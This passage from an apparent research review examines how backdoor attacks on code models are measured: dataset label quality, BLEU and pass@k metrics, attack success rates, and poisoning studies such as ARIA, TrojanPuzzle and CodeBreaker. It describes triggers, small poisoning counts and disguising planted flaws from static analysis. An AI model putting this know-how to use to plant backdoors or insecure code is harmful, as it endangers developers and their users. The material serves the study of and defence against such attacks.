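| CodeBERT | 10 | 63.61 | 63.04 | 95.50 |
| CodeT5 | 10 | 60.50 | 61.14 | 95.50 |
| StarCoder | 10 | 61.02 | 61.48 | 96.45 |

On CodeBERT, poisoning more of the data greatly raised the ASR and lowered accuracy by about half a point. The other two backdoored models were slightly more accurate than their clean counterparts.

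The researchers compared their attack with three earlier ones that insert or rename code. On CodeT5, one of the earlier attacks lowered accuracy by 1.2 points to 59.29%, which they present as a loss of utility. Another, with an ASR of 99.74%, raised accuracy to 63.62%, more than three points above the clean model. Given this larger gain, the 1.2-point drop is weak evidence of damage, and both changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

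The researchers report that 54.2% of Devign's examples are defective and 45.8% are non-defective, so a model that always answered "defective" would score about 54%. The clean models are only 6 to 9 points more accurate than that. With classes of nearly equal size, 100 extra misses and 100 fewer false alarms would leave accuracy unchanged. The defect detection results don't include recall, so a backdoored model could have answered "non-defective" somewhat more often without any change in the table.

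A trigger made from coding style can cause such a move by itself, because some ordinary functions already contain it. The researchers chose styles that occur in less than 10% of public code. Suppose the style appeared in 10% of the functions in the 1,000-function example, spread evenly, and a backdoor made the benign detector label all of them "safe". The detector would lose about 3 of its 30 catches and about 9 or 10 of its 95 false alarms. Accuracy would rise slightly, so the accidental activations would look like an improvement.

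The trigger-only control is also doubtful. The results give the clean CodeT5 and StarCoder models an ASR of 0.00%. Taken literally, this means neither model ever called a triggered defective function "non-defective", which is hard to believe of detectors that are wrong on almost 40% of clean functions. The zeros more likely mean that the clean models have no backdoor to activate.

The control would have helped interpret the study's own weak triggers. With CodeBERT and a poisoning rate of 1%, three of them had ASRs of 25% to 29% in one experiment and 6% to 11% in another. The experiments may differ in how long the model trained or in which functions counted toward the ASR. Without the control, an ASR of 25% could reflect a weak backdoor or just the model's usual rate of misses. The strongest triggers had ASRs of 95% or more, which ordinary misses could not plausibly explain.

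### What the labels in Devign are worth

Many studies of code models use the Devign dataset, often through a collection of coding benchmarks called CodeXGLUE. Ding and colleagues drew 50 functions that CodeXGLUE labels vulnerable and had three people, one of them a senior security expert, examine each. They found that only 24% were vulnerable. With a sample of 50, the true figure could be from about 14% to 37%, but even at 37%, most of the "vulnerable" labels would be wrong.

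The errors come from the labeling method. The dataset's makers had people pick out code changes that fixed security problems, then labeled every function those changes touched as vulnerable. Ding and colleagues found that many of the chosen changes fixed no security problem. The changes that did fix one often also altered other functions, for instance to adjust how they called the repaired function. Some flaws involve several functions together, and in those cases Ding and colleagues did not count the individual functions as vulnerable.

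Clean accuracy on Devign measures how well a model reproduces the dataset's labels, so a model loses a point when it correctly calls a mislabeled function safe. The ASR still measures whether the trigger controls the model's answer, but not how many real flaws the attacker could hide. If a trigger flipped the model's verdict to "non-defective" on 95 of 100 functions labeled "defective", and worked equally well on right and wrong labels, only about 23 of those verdicts would conceal a vulnerability.

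Only 0.6% of Devign's vulnerable test functions were exact copies of training functions, compared with 12.7% for BigVul, another widely used dataset of C and C++ code, and 18.9% for a third dataset, CVEFixes. Such copies inflate clean scores because a model can memorize their labels during training.

### Realistic data and better scores

Ding and colleagues built a replacement, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 benign ones. They labeled a function vulnerable if it was the only one changed by a security fix, or if an expert's description in a public vulnerability record identified it. In samples checked by hand, the first method's labels were right 86% of the time and the second's 92%. They also removed duplicates and split the data by date, so that models aren't trained on code newer than the code they are tested on.

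About 3% of PrimeVul's functions are vulnerable, so always answering "safe" gives an accuracy of about 97%. The 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul and 3.09% on PrimeVul. The two datasets differ in their labels, duplicates and class balance, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how well current models find vulnerabilities, but the problems with the data are the same whichever model is tested.

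A detector with an F1 of 3.09% most likely labels nearly all vulnerable code "safe" even without a backdoor, since flagging every function would give an F1 of nearly 6% when 3% of functions are vulnerable. An attacker could put almost any trigger in that code and record a near-perfect ASR, and the trigger-only control would be almost as high. Realistic data is therefore useful for backdoor tests only if the benign detector works reasonably well on it.

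Later work has found a flaw in PrimeVul too. *SecCodePRM* (2026) reports that vulnerable examples in BigVul and in PrimeVul's main, unpaired set can be three times as long as the secure ones on average. A model could get many answers right by judging length, and a trigger that adds lines to a function might change the verdict for the same reason. PrimeVul's flaws don't make the older datasets more reliable, though. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024) notes that other recent benchmarks also suggest that the common ones overstate how well models perform.

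Ding and colleagues propose two measurements that are harder to improve by answering "safe" more often. The first, the Vulnerability Detection Score, is the share of vulnerable functions missed after the tester adjusts the detector to keep its false alarm rate below a fixed limit, such as 0.5%. A lower score is better. In the 1,000-function example, the benign detector has a false alarm rate of 10% and the backdoored one 2%, so their recalls are not directly comparable. If the benign detector's recall also fell to 30% when adjusted to 2% false alarms, the backdoor would have made the model give fewer warnings without making it worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code. The unadjusted recall still matters to users, however, because they run the model as they receive it. The adjustment also requires a numerical score for each function, and a chat model that answers only with a CWE number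 or "safe" doesn't give one.

The second measurement uses the detector's plain "safe" or "vulnerable" answers. The tester shows the detector a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and counts the pair as correct only if the detector flags the first and passes the second. A detector that gives every function the same answer therefore scores zero. In this test, GPT-4 did no better than random guessing, even when it reasoned step by step.

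Pairs of vulnerable and secure functions would suit backdoor evaluation well, because adding the trigger to both shows whether a benign detector can still tell them apart and whether a backdoored one labels both safe. Writing a secure version of each of the 47 items in ARIA's detection test would also fill the gap in that test.

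## Code comment generation: text quality and planted text

In comment generation, unlike in vulnerability detection, a benign model would almost never produce the target output by chance. Partly for this reason, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose the task for *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* Measuring clean-task utility is harder because two good comments on the same function may share few words.

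### Whole sentences and planted strings

In some attacks, the trigger makes the model write one fixed sentence as the whole comment, and that sentence describes something the function doesn't do. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the output matches the sentence exactly. In the ARIA study, the target is a link inside an otherwise normal comment, and the attack succeeds if the link appears anywhere in the output.

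Requiring an exact match to the target sentence can undercount successful attacks. If the target is "Checks the password and logs the user in," a model that writes "Checks the password, then logs the user in" misleads the reader just as well but is counted as a failure. Paraphrase matters less when the target is a link, because a link has to be exact to work. But searching for the link can overcount, because a comment that warns readers not to open the link, or that contains only the link, would count as a success. Reading a sample of the successes and failures would catch both kinds of mistake.

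Randomness in the output can have a similar effect to paraphrase. Wang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1.2 on models trained at a poisoning rate of 0.05%. On CodeT5, the ASR nearly halved for two of the three types of trigger. In some of those failures, the model may have produced the target sentence with a word changed. At poisoning rates of 0.5% and 5%, the ASR stayed above 94% at every temperature.

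Truncation can affect either the generated comment or the input code. If a length limit cuts off a long comment just before the link, the test records a failure even though the backdoor worked. This rarely happens when the target is a short fixed sentence. Input limits affect both kinds of target, because the model can't respond to a trigger it never receives. Wang and colleagues cut each function to 320 tokens (words or pieces of words) and placed the trigger after a randomly chosen statement, so in a long function it could fall beyond the limit. It makes sense to count such cases as failures when measuring how often the attack works in practice, but to exclude them when measuring how well the model learned the backdoor.

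### BLEU-4 on one comment

Many studies score clean comments with BLEU, a machine translation metric that compares the model's comment with one a person wrote. BLEU-4 counts the n-grams, or runs of one to four consecutive words, that match. If the human comment is "returns the number of active users" and the model writes "counts the active users", the matches are three single words ("the", "active" and "users") and one two-word run ("active users").

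| Length of run | Runs in the model's comment | Also in the human comment | Plain ratio | Smoothed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 4 | 3 ("the", "active", "users") | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 words | 3 | 1 ("active users") | 1/3 | 2/4 |
| 3 words | 2 | 0 | 0/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 words | 1 | 0 | 0/1 | 1/2 |

The score combines the four ratios, p₁ to p₄, by multiplying them and taking the fourth root. Without smoothing, a single zero ratio would make the score zero, which happens often with short comments. One common smoothing method, used in the last column, adds 1 to both counts for runs of two or more words. The product of the smoothed ratios is 0.0625, and its fourth root is 0.5.

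These ratios only check the words the model wrote, so a very short comment could score well by leaving things out. The brevity penalty (BP) corrects for that. With c words in the model's comment and r in the human one,

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

Here c is 4 and r is 6, so BP is e^(−0.5), or about 0.607. The final score is 0.303, which papers usually print as 30.3. Without smoothing, the score would have been 0.

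The comment "returns the number of inactive users" is wrong, but it scores 63.9 by the same method, more than twice the correct comment's score. It differs from the human comment by only one word, and although that word reverses the meaning, BLEU does not measure meaning.

A tester also has to combine the scores of many comments. *Understanding Code Semantics* (2023) describes a widely used procedure, in which a script from the CodeXGLUE benchmarks computes a smoothed BLEU-4 score for each comment and averages the scores. Corpus-level BLEU instead adds up the counts for all comments before calculating any ratios. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) attributes differences between versions of BLEU partly to this choice and to the smoothing method. A tester therefore needs to score the benign and backdoored models with the same script.

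### Small differences in BLEU

Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021), in *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks*, compared automatic scores with human assessments of the same summaries. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) reports that none of the metrics in that study reliably indicated which of two systems people would prefer when the systems differed by less than two points. For larger differences of up to five points, METEOR and chrF became highly reliable, but corpus-level BLEU did not.

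A backdoored model that scores one BLEU point below its benign baseline may therefore write comments that people like just as much, or more. Likewise, a one-point gain may not mean that people like the comments better. A fall from 19 to 3 would still be good evidence that something had gone badly wrong in training, so BLEU is a useful check for serious damage.

Other studies have reached similar conclusions about BLEU. *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022) found that newer metrics follow human ratings of individual comments more closely than BLEU does, but still recommends reporting corpus-level BLEU for consistency with earlier work. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023) describes an experiment in which BLEU did not correlate with how well participants understood the documented code. However, a review, *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization*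 (2026), includes some work in which higher BLEU went with higher human ratings and some in which the link was weak.

BLEU is also a poor way to detect accidental activations, so the false trigger rate has to be measured separately. Suppose a model averages 19.3 BLEU and its backdoor inserts the attacker's sentence into the comments for 1.2% of clean functions. Even if each of those comments scored zero, the average would fall by only about 0.23 points.

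### Twenty poisoned examples

Wang and colleagues trained CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART to summarise Java functions from CodeSearchNet, a large collection of functions and comments from GitHub. They used three types of trigger: a fixed line of dead code, a line of dead code built from a template, and a comment that CodeT5+ wrote to suit each function. They measured the ASR, the false trigger rate and smoothed BLEU-4 on 10,000 test functions. The benign models scored 19.3, 19.2 and 18.3 on BLEU.

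Poisoning one of 10,000 training examples had no effect. Poisoning ten gave an ASR above 80% for every combination of model and trigger except one. At poisoning rates of 0.5% to 1%, the ASR was always above 95% and the false trigger rate was mostly below 0.1%. The false trigger rate reached 1.2% on CodeT5 when 10% of the data was poisoned.

Wang and colleagues then kept the number of poisoned examples at 20 and added clean ones. About half of the repositories in the Java collection contribute at least 20 functions, so one compromised repository could supply all 20 poisoned examples. PLBART did not learn the backdoor from any of the sets of 100,000 to 300,000 examples. The table shows the ASR for the other two models.

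| Model | Trigger | 20 in 300,000 | 20 in 454,451 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | Fixed line | 82.9% | 2.16% |
| CodeT5 | Template | 51.8% | 14.1% |
| CodeT5 | Written for each function | under 2% | 0% |
| CodeT5+ | Fixed line | 61.1% | 2.94% |
| CodeT5+ | Template | 10.3% | 0.16% |
| CodeT5+ | Written for each function | about 49% | 0.02% |

With 20 poisoned samples out of 454,451, the ASR was 14.1% for one of the six combinations and below 3% for the other five. Wang and colleagues write that 20 samples are enough to implant a backdoor, which is true for some of the combinations, but the backdoor is weak. They also claim an ASR of more than 80% with 20 samples in 300,000, which holds for only one of the six combinations.

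Still, a low ASR is stronger evidence of a backdoor here than in vulnerability detection. At an ASR of 2.16%, the model produces the same irrelevant sentence for about 216 of 10,000 functions, which ordinary mistakes could not cause. The 0.02% ASR is only two functions, too few to distinguish from accidental activations on clean code.

The results also vary in ways that dataset size doesn't explain. With the template trigger on CodeT5, the ASR was about 10% with 250,000 examples and 51.8% with 300,000, although the extra clean data should have weakened the backdoor. Another training run could easily have given a different figure. The ASR also depends on when training stops. For CodeT5+ with the fixed trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.05%, it fell from over 90% after four passes through the data to about 25% after ten.

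A poisoning rate alone can also be misleading. At the same 0.01% rate, one poisoned example in 10,000 had no effect on CodeT5 or CodeT5+, but 20 in 200,000 produced working backdoors with all three types of trigger. Papers should report the number of poisoned examples as well as the rate.

Wang and colleagues calculated BLEU for every experiment but discuss it only where it fell more than 5% below the clean model's score. If they mean a relative fall, the cutoff is about one BLEU point. They mention no such fall in the experiments with 20 poisoned examples. They also don't discuss any increases, so readers would need the full results to see whether poisoning ever coincided with a better score.

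The one fall they discuss came from the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, raising it from 1 to 32 cut the average ASR from over 80% to under 5%. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ kept a BLEU above 17, but PLBART fell to 2.7. PLBART had barely learned to write comments at that setting, so its failure to learn the backdoor is not good evidence that larger batches protect a working model. Its low BLEU also shows why the benign baseline needs the same batch size. Otherwise, a tester could blame the poisoned data for damage done by the training settings.

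### Triggers fitted to each function

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced AFRAIDOOR, which renames variables differently in each function instead of inserting the same dead code everywhere. They trained a small model on clean data, used it to find names that pushed its output towards the target, and then poisoned 5% of the training data for three larger models. The ASR for code summarisation was 98.53% on CodeBERT, 93.78% on PLBART and 95.51% on CodeT5, slightly below the 100% that dead-code triggers reached on all three.

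Yang and colleagues chose the names using data from the same source as the attacked models' training data. A real attacker might not know what that data will be. In *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that choose names using data from a different source. They compared AFRAIDOOR with their own attack, STAB, on three collections of Python code. STAB also renames variables, but it finds the names with a model trained so that small changes to its weights hardly affect its performance. Chang and colleagues expected these names to work on models trained on other data.

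When CodeT5 was trained on the Py150 collection and the names also came from Py150, AFRAIDOOR and STAB had almost the same ASR, at 80.92% and 81.36%. With names from CodeSearchNet, AFRAIDOOR fell to 68.17%, while STAB fell only to 79.83%. Using the same collection for training and names would have hidden this difference and overstated how well AFRAIDOOR works on unknown data.

The table gives STAB's results on code summarisation, averaged over the three sources of names. The target was again a whole fixed sentence.

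| Training data | BLEU, benign | BLEU, CodeT5 with STAB | BLEU, PLBART with STAB | ASR, CodeT5 | ASR, PLBART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Py150 | 15.88 | 15.82 | 17.09 | 80.13% | 79.65% |
| CodeSearchNet | 13.99 | 14.04 | 12.72 | 96.43% | 96.63% |
| Python packages | 11.74 | 11.45 | 11.24 | 83.35% | 83.67% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that STAB maintains performance on clean inputs. CodeT5's scores change by only 0.29 points at most. The comparison for PLBART is doubtful, because they give one benign score for each dataset and don't name the model it belongs to. That model is probably CodeT5, because on their other task, predicting a function's name, the benign scores are close to those of the backdoored CodeT5 and up to about six points above those of the backdoored PLBART. If it is CodeT5, PLBART has no benign baseline, and its apparent gain of 1.21 points on Py150 may only be a difference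 between the two models.

A baseline from another paper would not help. Yang and colleagues report a BLEU of 18.61 for a benign CodeT5 on Python functions from CodeSearchNet, while Chang and colleagues' scores for CodeSearchNet are about 14. Both groups trained the small version of CodeT5, but on different numbers of examples, and they may have prepared the data differently.

Chang and colleagues also report no trigger-only control. A benign model is unlikely to produce a whole fixed sentence, but the control would be more useful here than with dead code, because the attack chooses names by their effect on a model trained on clean data.

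### Language models as judges

People can tell that "counts the active users" is correct and "returns the number of inactive users" is not, but human evaluation takes a lot of work and researchers seldom do it (*Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?*, 2024). Some researchers now use a language model instead. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (2025) tested a basic version in which the model gives each summary an overall score, and found that it worked as well as earlier metrics or better. The model can read the code itself, so it can also score comments on functions that have no reference comment.

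A judge may have biases that affect the comparison between a benign and a backdoored model. Biases about length and style matter particularly for instruction backdoors, because the instruction can change both. If a backdoored instruction includes a request for more detail and the judge scores long comments higher, the score will rise even if the descriptions are no more accurate.

A tester can check for this by comparing comments of similar length, or by giving the judge a plain and a polished version of the same description. Some comments should also go to human raters. The tester can also add the attacker's link to good benign comments and see how the score changes, since a judge might penalise the link as irrelevant or reward it as helpful documentation.

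### ARIA's comment test

The trigger in ARIA's comment test was an ordinary import of a popular web library, and all 72 test functions contained it. Chen and colleagues removed the existing comments and asked each model to write new ones. The attacker's link appeared in 94.5% of the comments on average, the same rate as with the word-based attack of Zhang and colleagues. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a different library as the trigger, the attack success rate ranged from 74.1% to 100.0% across the four models.

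In the main test, Mistral-Large had a false trigger rate of 0.185 on the 28 functions that did not import the library. Nothing except the instruction would lead the model to write this link, so the comments on almost one in five of these functions revealed the backdoor to anyone who read them.

The number of functions behind these rates is uncertain. Most of the printed rates for individual models are multiples of 1/27, both with the trigger (0.852 is 23/27) and without it (0.185 is 5/27). Neither 72 nor 28 functions would give those figures.

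GPT-5.2 rated comment quality from 0 to 1, based on whether the comments were correct and complete. Chen and colleagues treat this as clean-task utility but don't state which functions the scored comments described. They mention the 28 trigger-free functions only in connection with the false trigger rate, which suggests that the quality score came from the 72 functions with the trigger. However, the benign instruction has an average quality of 0.229 in the ordinary condition and 0.225 in the trigger-only control, which could mean that the two conditions used different functions. Small variations in the models' outputs or the judge's scores could also explain such a small gap.

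If the score came from the 72 functions, it does not measure clean-task utility. Nearly all of ARIA's comments on those functions contained the link, so the judge was scoring the attack's output. An attacker would care about that score, because a good description makes the link more believable. But a developer working on code without the library would get different comments, which could be better or worse.

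The link alone probably doesn't explain why ARIA scored above the benign instruction. Zhang and colleagues' attack inserted the link just as often but had lower average quality than the benign instruction. Something else in ARIA's instructions, such as a better description of the task, is more likely to have helped. To measure clean-task utility directly, Chen and colleagues could have scored both instructions on the 28 trigger-free functions. They could also have removed the import from the 72 functions, since a model can still describe code that no longer runs.

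The scores are also problematically low, averaging between 0.183 and 0.267 out of a maximum of 1 for the benign instruction and all four attacks. Current commercial models can usually describe a short web function reasonably well, so a strict judge seems a more likely explanation than terrible comments. Chen and colleagues don't explain what a score of 0.25 means, so it is hard to know whether a developer would find a comment with that score useful.

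Scores this low leave little room for a decline. If an attack halved the judge's average score, the drop would be only about 0.11, which looks small on a scale from 0 to 1. Percentages, however, can make small differences look large. ARIA's lead of 0.038 over the benign instruction is a 17% improvement, but with 27 functions it could come from four comments that each scored 0.25 higher.

The lead probably isn't just random variation in the models' wording, because the quality score on GPT-5.4 stayed between 0.282 and 0.296 across six temperatures. The lead could still reflect bias in the judge's scoring, since ARIA's search accepted an instruction only if it scored at least as well as the benign one, presumably with the same judge. A second judge from another company, or a few human raters who don't know which instruction produced which comment, could test for this bias.

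## Code generation: pass rates and insecure output

Clean-task utility is easier to measure in code generation than in comment generation because testers can run the generated program. They give the model a task, run its program through a set of tests, and count a pass only if every test succeeds. Many studies use HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with tests. Attack success is harder to judge because a program can contain the attacker's flaw and still be useless to the attacker, for example if it crashes on startup.

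### pass@k

Most models write a different program each time they get the same task, so testers usually ask for several. pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. To estimate it, a tester generates n programs for a task, with n at least as large as k, and counts how many pass. If c of them pass, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that all fail. The fraction is therefore the share of possible batches with no working program. The tester subtracts it from 1 and averages the result over all tasks.

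Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a task and 3 of them pass.

pass@1 = 1 − C(7, 1) ÷ C(10, 1) = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30

pass@5 = 1 − C(7, 5) ÷ C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 = 0.917

Both figures describe the same 10 programs. Treating 0.30 as each program's chance of passing and calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 0.832. This shortcut gives answers that are too low on average, so scores from the two methods are not comparable.

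A pass@5 of 0.917 is useful only to someone who can find a working program among the five, for instance by running tests. A developer who accepts the first suggestion gets a working program 30% of the time. The choice of k matters less at low temperatures. At temperature 0 the programs are nearly identical, so pass@5 almost equals pass@1.

### Attack success over several outputs

In *Double Backdoored*, Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024) apply the pass@k formula to attacks, replacing c, the number of correct outputs, with the number of malicious ones. The result, ASR@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of k outputs contains malicious code. If 3 of 10 outputs are malicious, ASR@1 is 30% and ASR@5 is 91.7%.

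The attack success rate and the pass rate should be computed with the same k. Comparing the attack's 91.7% at k = 5 with a pass@1 of 30% would make the attack look three times as reliable as the model's ordinary work, although the model produces malicious and working programs equally often. Even with the same k, the two scores may come from different programs. If the 3 working programs and the 3 malicious ones don't overlap, both scores are 91.7% at k = 5, but a developer who rejects programs that fail the tests would never accept a malicious one.

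*SOSecure* (2025) defines two related security measures. Vulnerable@k is the probability that at least one of k programs is vulnerable, and secure@k is the probability that none are. A larger k raises pass@k and lowers secure@k. If 3 of 10 programs are vulnerable, secure@1 is 70% and secure@5 is 8.3%.

The trigger-only control also needs to use the same k as the attack. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), an early study of code-completion models, tested attacks on four types of flaw, with 40 prompts for each. It generated 50 suggestions per prompt and measured attack@k, which counts a success if any of the first k suggestions contains the target. Before poisoning, the model never wrote two of the flaws. For path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, the rate was 2.5% at k = 1 and 12.5% at k = 50. For SQL injection, it rose from 2.5% to 10%, so a control measured at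 k = 1 would be far too low to compare with attack@50.

The choice of k can also change how attacks compare. On path traversal, the best attack@10 rates for the study's three attacks were 80%, 80% and 55%, while the attack@50 rates were 80%, 80% and 77.5%. The third attack therefore trails the others by 25 percentage points at k = 10 but by only 2.5 at k = 50.

After three passes through the training data, the poisoned models averaged 5.29% pass@1 on HumanEval, a test of clean-task utility, compared with 4.5% for a model trained on clean data. At k = 50, the clean model scored higher, with 17.68% compared with 14.63% for the poisoned models. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of real code, and found no harm from the poisoning. Measuring perplexity doesn't require running any programs, so it can stay the same while the pass rate changes.

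*TrojanPuzzle* measures attack success at three temperatures and reports the highest of the three rates, which it describes as standard practice. This slightly overstates the success rate a developer would experience, because a developer uses one temperature, and it may not be the one at which the attack works best. Any control would also have to use the highest of three rates.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, report two counts, which avoids having to choose between a small and a large k. Their attack, CodeBreaker, makes a model suggest code with a disguised security flaw. They generated 10 suggestions for each of 40 prompts, then counted the prompts with at least one insecure suggestion (corresponding to ASR@10) and the total number of insecure suggestions (corresponding to ASR@1). The table shows one version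 of the attack with two kinds of trigger.

| Trigger and training | Triggered prompts with an insecure suggestion, of 40 | Insecure suggestions, of 400 | Clean prompts with an insecure suggestion, of 40 | Insecure suggestions, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, one pass | 23 | 185 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated code, one pass | 20 | 161 | 16 | 80 |
| Unrelated code, three passes | 19 | 154 | 6 | 12 |

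After one training pass with the code trigger, half of the triggered prompts and 40% of the clean ones led to at least one insecure suggestion, so the trigger made little difference by this measure. But 40% of all suggestions for triggered prompts were insecure, compared with 20% for clean prompts, so the trigger doubled the chance that any given suggestion was insecure. More training greatly reduced the false triggers and hardly changed attack success.

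### Deciding whether a program is insecure

All of these rates depend on how testers check for success. For generated programs, they mostly search for a text pattern, run a static analysis tool (which inspects code without running it), or run the program and try to exploit it.

| Success test | What it can wrongly count | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | The target text in a comment, in code that never runs, or in a program that doesn't work | The same flaw written another way |
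| Static analysis | A suspicious operation that no attacker could reach | Flaws the tool has no rule for, and disguised flaws |
| Running an exploit | A crash or odd response that the test mistakes for a successful attack | Flaws that need a different attack input, and programs that don't start in the test environment |

One advantage of a narrow text pattern is that it can separate the attacker's flaw from the model's ordinary mistakes. *TrojanPuzzle* counted only the specific form of SQL injection that the attack aimed for as a success, and excluded other insecure queries that would also endanger the developer. This is sensible for testing whether the backdoor works, but it undercounts the insecure code a developer receives.

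A text pattern used to detect insecure code has to match the flaw the attack targets. Chen and colleagues searched ARIA's programs for such patterns and report an average ASR of 0.887 for cross-site scripting and 0.575 for SQL injection. Their SQL injection pattern, as printed, matches a different form of the flaw from the one they describe as the target. If they used it as printed, it would have missed programs with the intended form, which could explain some of the gap between the two rates.

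Static analysis can recognise a flaw written in several ways, but it finds the model's ordinary flaws as well as planted ones, so the trigger-only control becomes more important. It also works badly against attacks designed to evade it. Yan and colleagues disguised their target code so that common analysis tools would not flag it. A tester who measured success with one of those tools could record an ASR near zero for a working backdoor.

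Yan and colleagues give two counts of insecure suggestions for the earlier attacks in their comparison, before and after removing those that a tool would detect. For one attack, the count falls from 154 out of 400 suggestions to zero. The first count measures how much insecure code the model writes, and the second measures how much would reach a developer who scans every suggestion and discards whatever the scanner flags. Many developers don't do that, so the zero doesn't mean the attack failed.

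They also checked 10,800 suggestions by hand and excluded those whose planted code was incomplete or garbled. Depending on the version of the attack, 84.6% to 98.2% of the suggestions related to the target contained complete planted code. Some failures came from a limit of 128 tokens per suggestion, which cut off the end of the longest version. The check covered only the planted code, not whether the rest of the program did what the developer wanted.

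### What the SALLM and CWEval tests check

Siddiq and colleagues use both static analysis and execution in SALLM, the benchmark behind most of the ARIA tests. They run each generated program in an isolated container and compare its behaviour with what a secure program would do. The tests for function and security are separate, so a tester can score each on its own.

Before testing, the SALLM software tries to repair programs with syntax errors and removes those that still don't compile. This removal affects the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a backdoored model writes 100 programs, 40 still don't compile after repair, and 45 of the rest are insecure. The ASR is 75% when calculated over the 60 remaining programs but 45% over all 100 original tasks.

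A security test that runs the generated program can still misjudge whether it is secure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) describes a SALLM test for a flaw that lets users delete protected files. The test checks for an expected error message but not whether the protected file still exists, so a program could pass after deleting the file, and a secure program could fail because it prints a different message. Other sampled SALLM tests check only the status of a response or whether outputs are unique.

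*CWEval* (2025) presents a benchmark whose security tests check a program's behavior more directly. For a path traversal task in JavaScript, the test creates real files, runs the program and checks what it returns. The tester also runs a deliberately unsafe solution to confirm that the test catches it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) chose CWEval partly because a program fails only if it behaves insecurely under attack, not if it merely resembles a vulnerable pattern. It calls a program that passes the functional tests "functionally plausible" because a limited set of tests can't prove a program correct.

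CWEval's two versions of pass@k are func@k, which counts programs that pass the functional tests, and func-sec@k, which counts programs that also pass the security tests. If 6 of 10 programs work and 4 of those are secure, func@1 is 60% and func-sec@1 is 40%.

A security score that ignores whether the code works can be badly misleading, since a program that does nothing is usually secure. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) criticises an earlier security rate for ignoring this and for removing duplicate programs before counting. If a model wrote the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once, that rate would be 50%, although a developer would get the vulnerable program nine times out of ten. The paper proposes one score for programs that both work and are secure, and another for how often working programs are secure.

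For clean-task utility in a backdoor study, func@k is usually a better choice than a combined score such as func-sec@1, with security reported separately. A combined score can hide a change in either part. If an instruction makes a model's programs slightly more secure but less likely to work, func-sec@1 might not change. On triggered inputs, a program with the attacker's flaw fails the security test by design, so a successful attack lowers the combined score whether or not the programs still work.

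It is unclear whether the ARIA study's pass rates measure only function or also security. Chen and colleagues define Pass@1 as the share of programs that pass "all unit tests" on the first attempt, and SALLM has tests for both. If they ran both kinds, their clean-task utility for code generation (0.715 on average for cross-site scripting, against 0.688 with the benign instruction) partly measures how securely the model writes code. They also don't mention any tests for their GitHub samples, so the pass rates may come only from the SALLM tasks.

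### One attack, several success rates

Suppose a tester gives a backdoored model 100 triggered tasks and collects one program for each. The target pattern appears in 80 programs. Fifty of those 80 also do what the developer asked, and an exploit works on 45 of the 50.

| Question | Programs counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the trigger produce the attacker's code? | Contains the pattern | 80% |
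| How often does the attacker's code come in a working program? | Contains the pattern and works | 50% |
| How often does the developer get a working program that an attacker can exploit? | Contains the pattern, works and is exploitable | 45% |

The 80% figure is the best measure of whether the model learned the backdoor. The 45% figure is closer to the risk to a developer who runs tests and discards programs that fail. It could understate that risk, because the developer might repair one of the 30 broken programs without removing the flaw. Both figures need a trigger-only control scored with the same success test.

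Papers often report the ASR and the pass rate on triggered tasks, but not how many programs both work and contain the insecure pattern. Suppose that 80 of 100 programs contain the pattern and 50 of those work, as do 15 of the other 20. The paper would report an ASR of 80% and a pass rate of 65%. Those figures show only that between 45 and 65 programs both work and contain the pattern. The minimum is 45 because 80 and 65 add up to 45 more than the total of 100, and the maximum is 65 because only 65 programs work. Finding the actual number, 50, requires results for each program.

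### The planted statement and the whole function

In *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured the two parts separately. They put backdoors into PLBART and CodeT5 during pre-training, then fine-tuned the models on clean task data, as an unsuspecting user would. Depending on the trigger, the model was meant to insert a faulty statement, delete a statement or change an operator.

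At the statement level, an attack succeeds if the model makes the intended change. At the function level, the model must also write the rest of the function exactly as in the reference answer. The table shows results for attacks that make CodeT5 insert a faulty statement. The clean score is exact match, the share of outputs identical to the reference. The backdoored model's clean score was within a point of the benign model's on every task.

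| Task | Exact match on clean inputs | Statement-level ASR | Function-level ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating C# to Java | 66.00% | 99.80% | 61.30% |
| Translating Java to C# | 66.70% | 96.20% | 55.20% |
| Writing Java from a description | 21.15% | 83.75% | 11.70% |
| Fixing bugs, short functions | 20.40% | 66.24% | 9.90% |
| Fixing bugs, medium-length functions | 6.62% | 64.31% | 3.57% |

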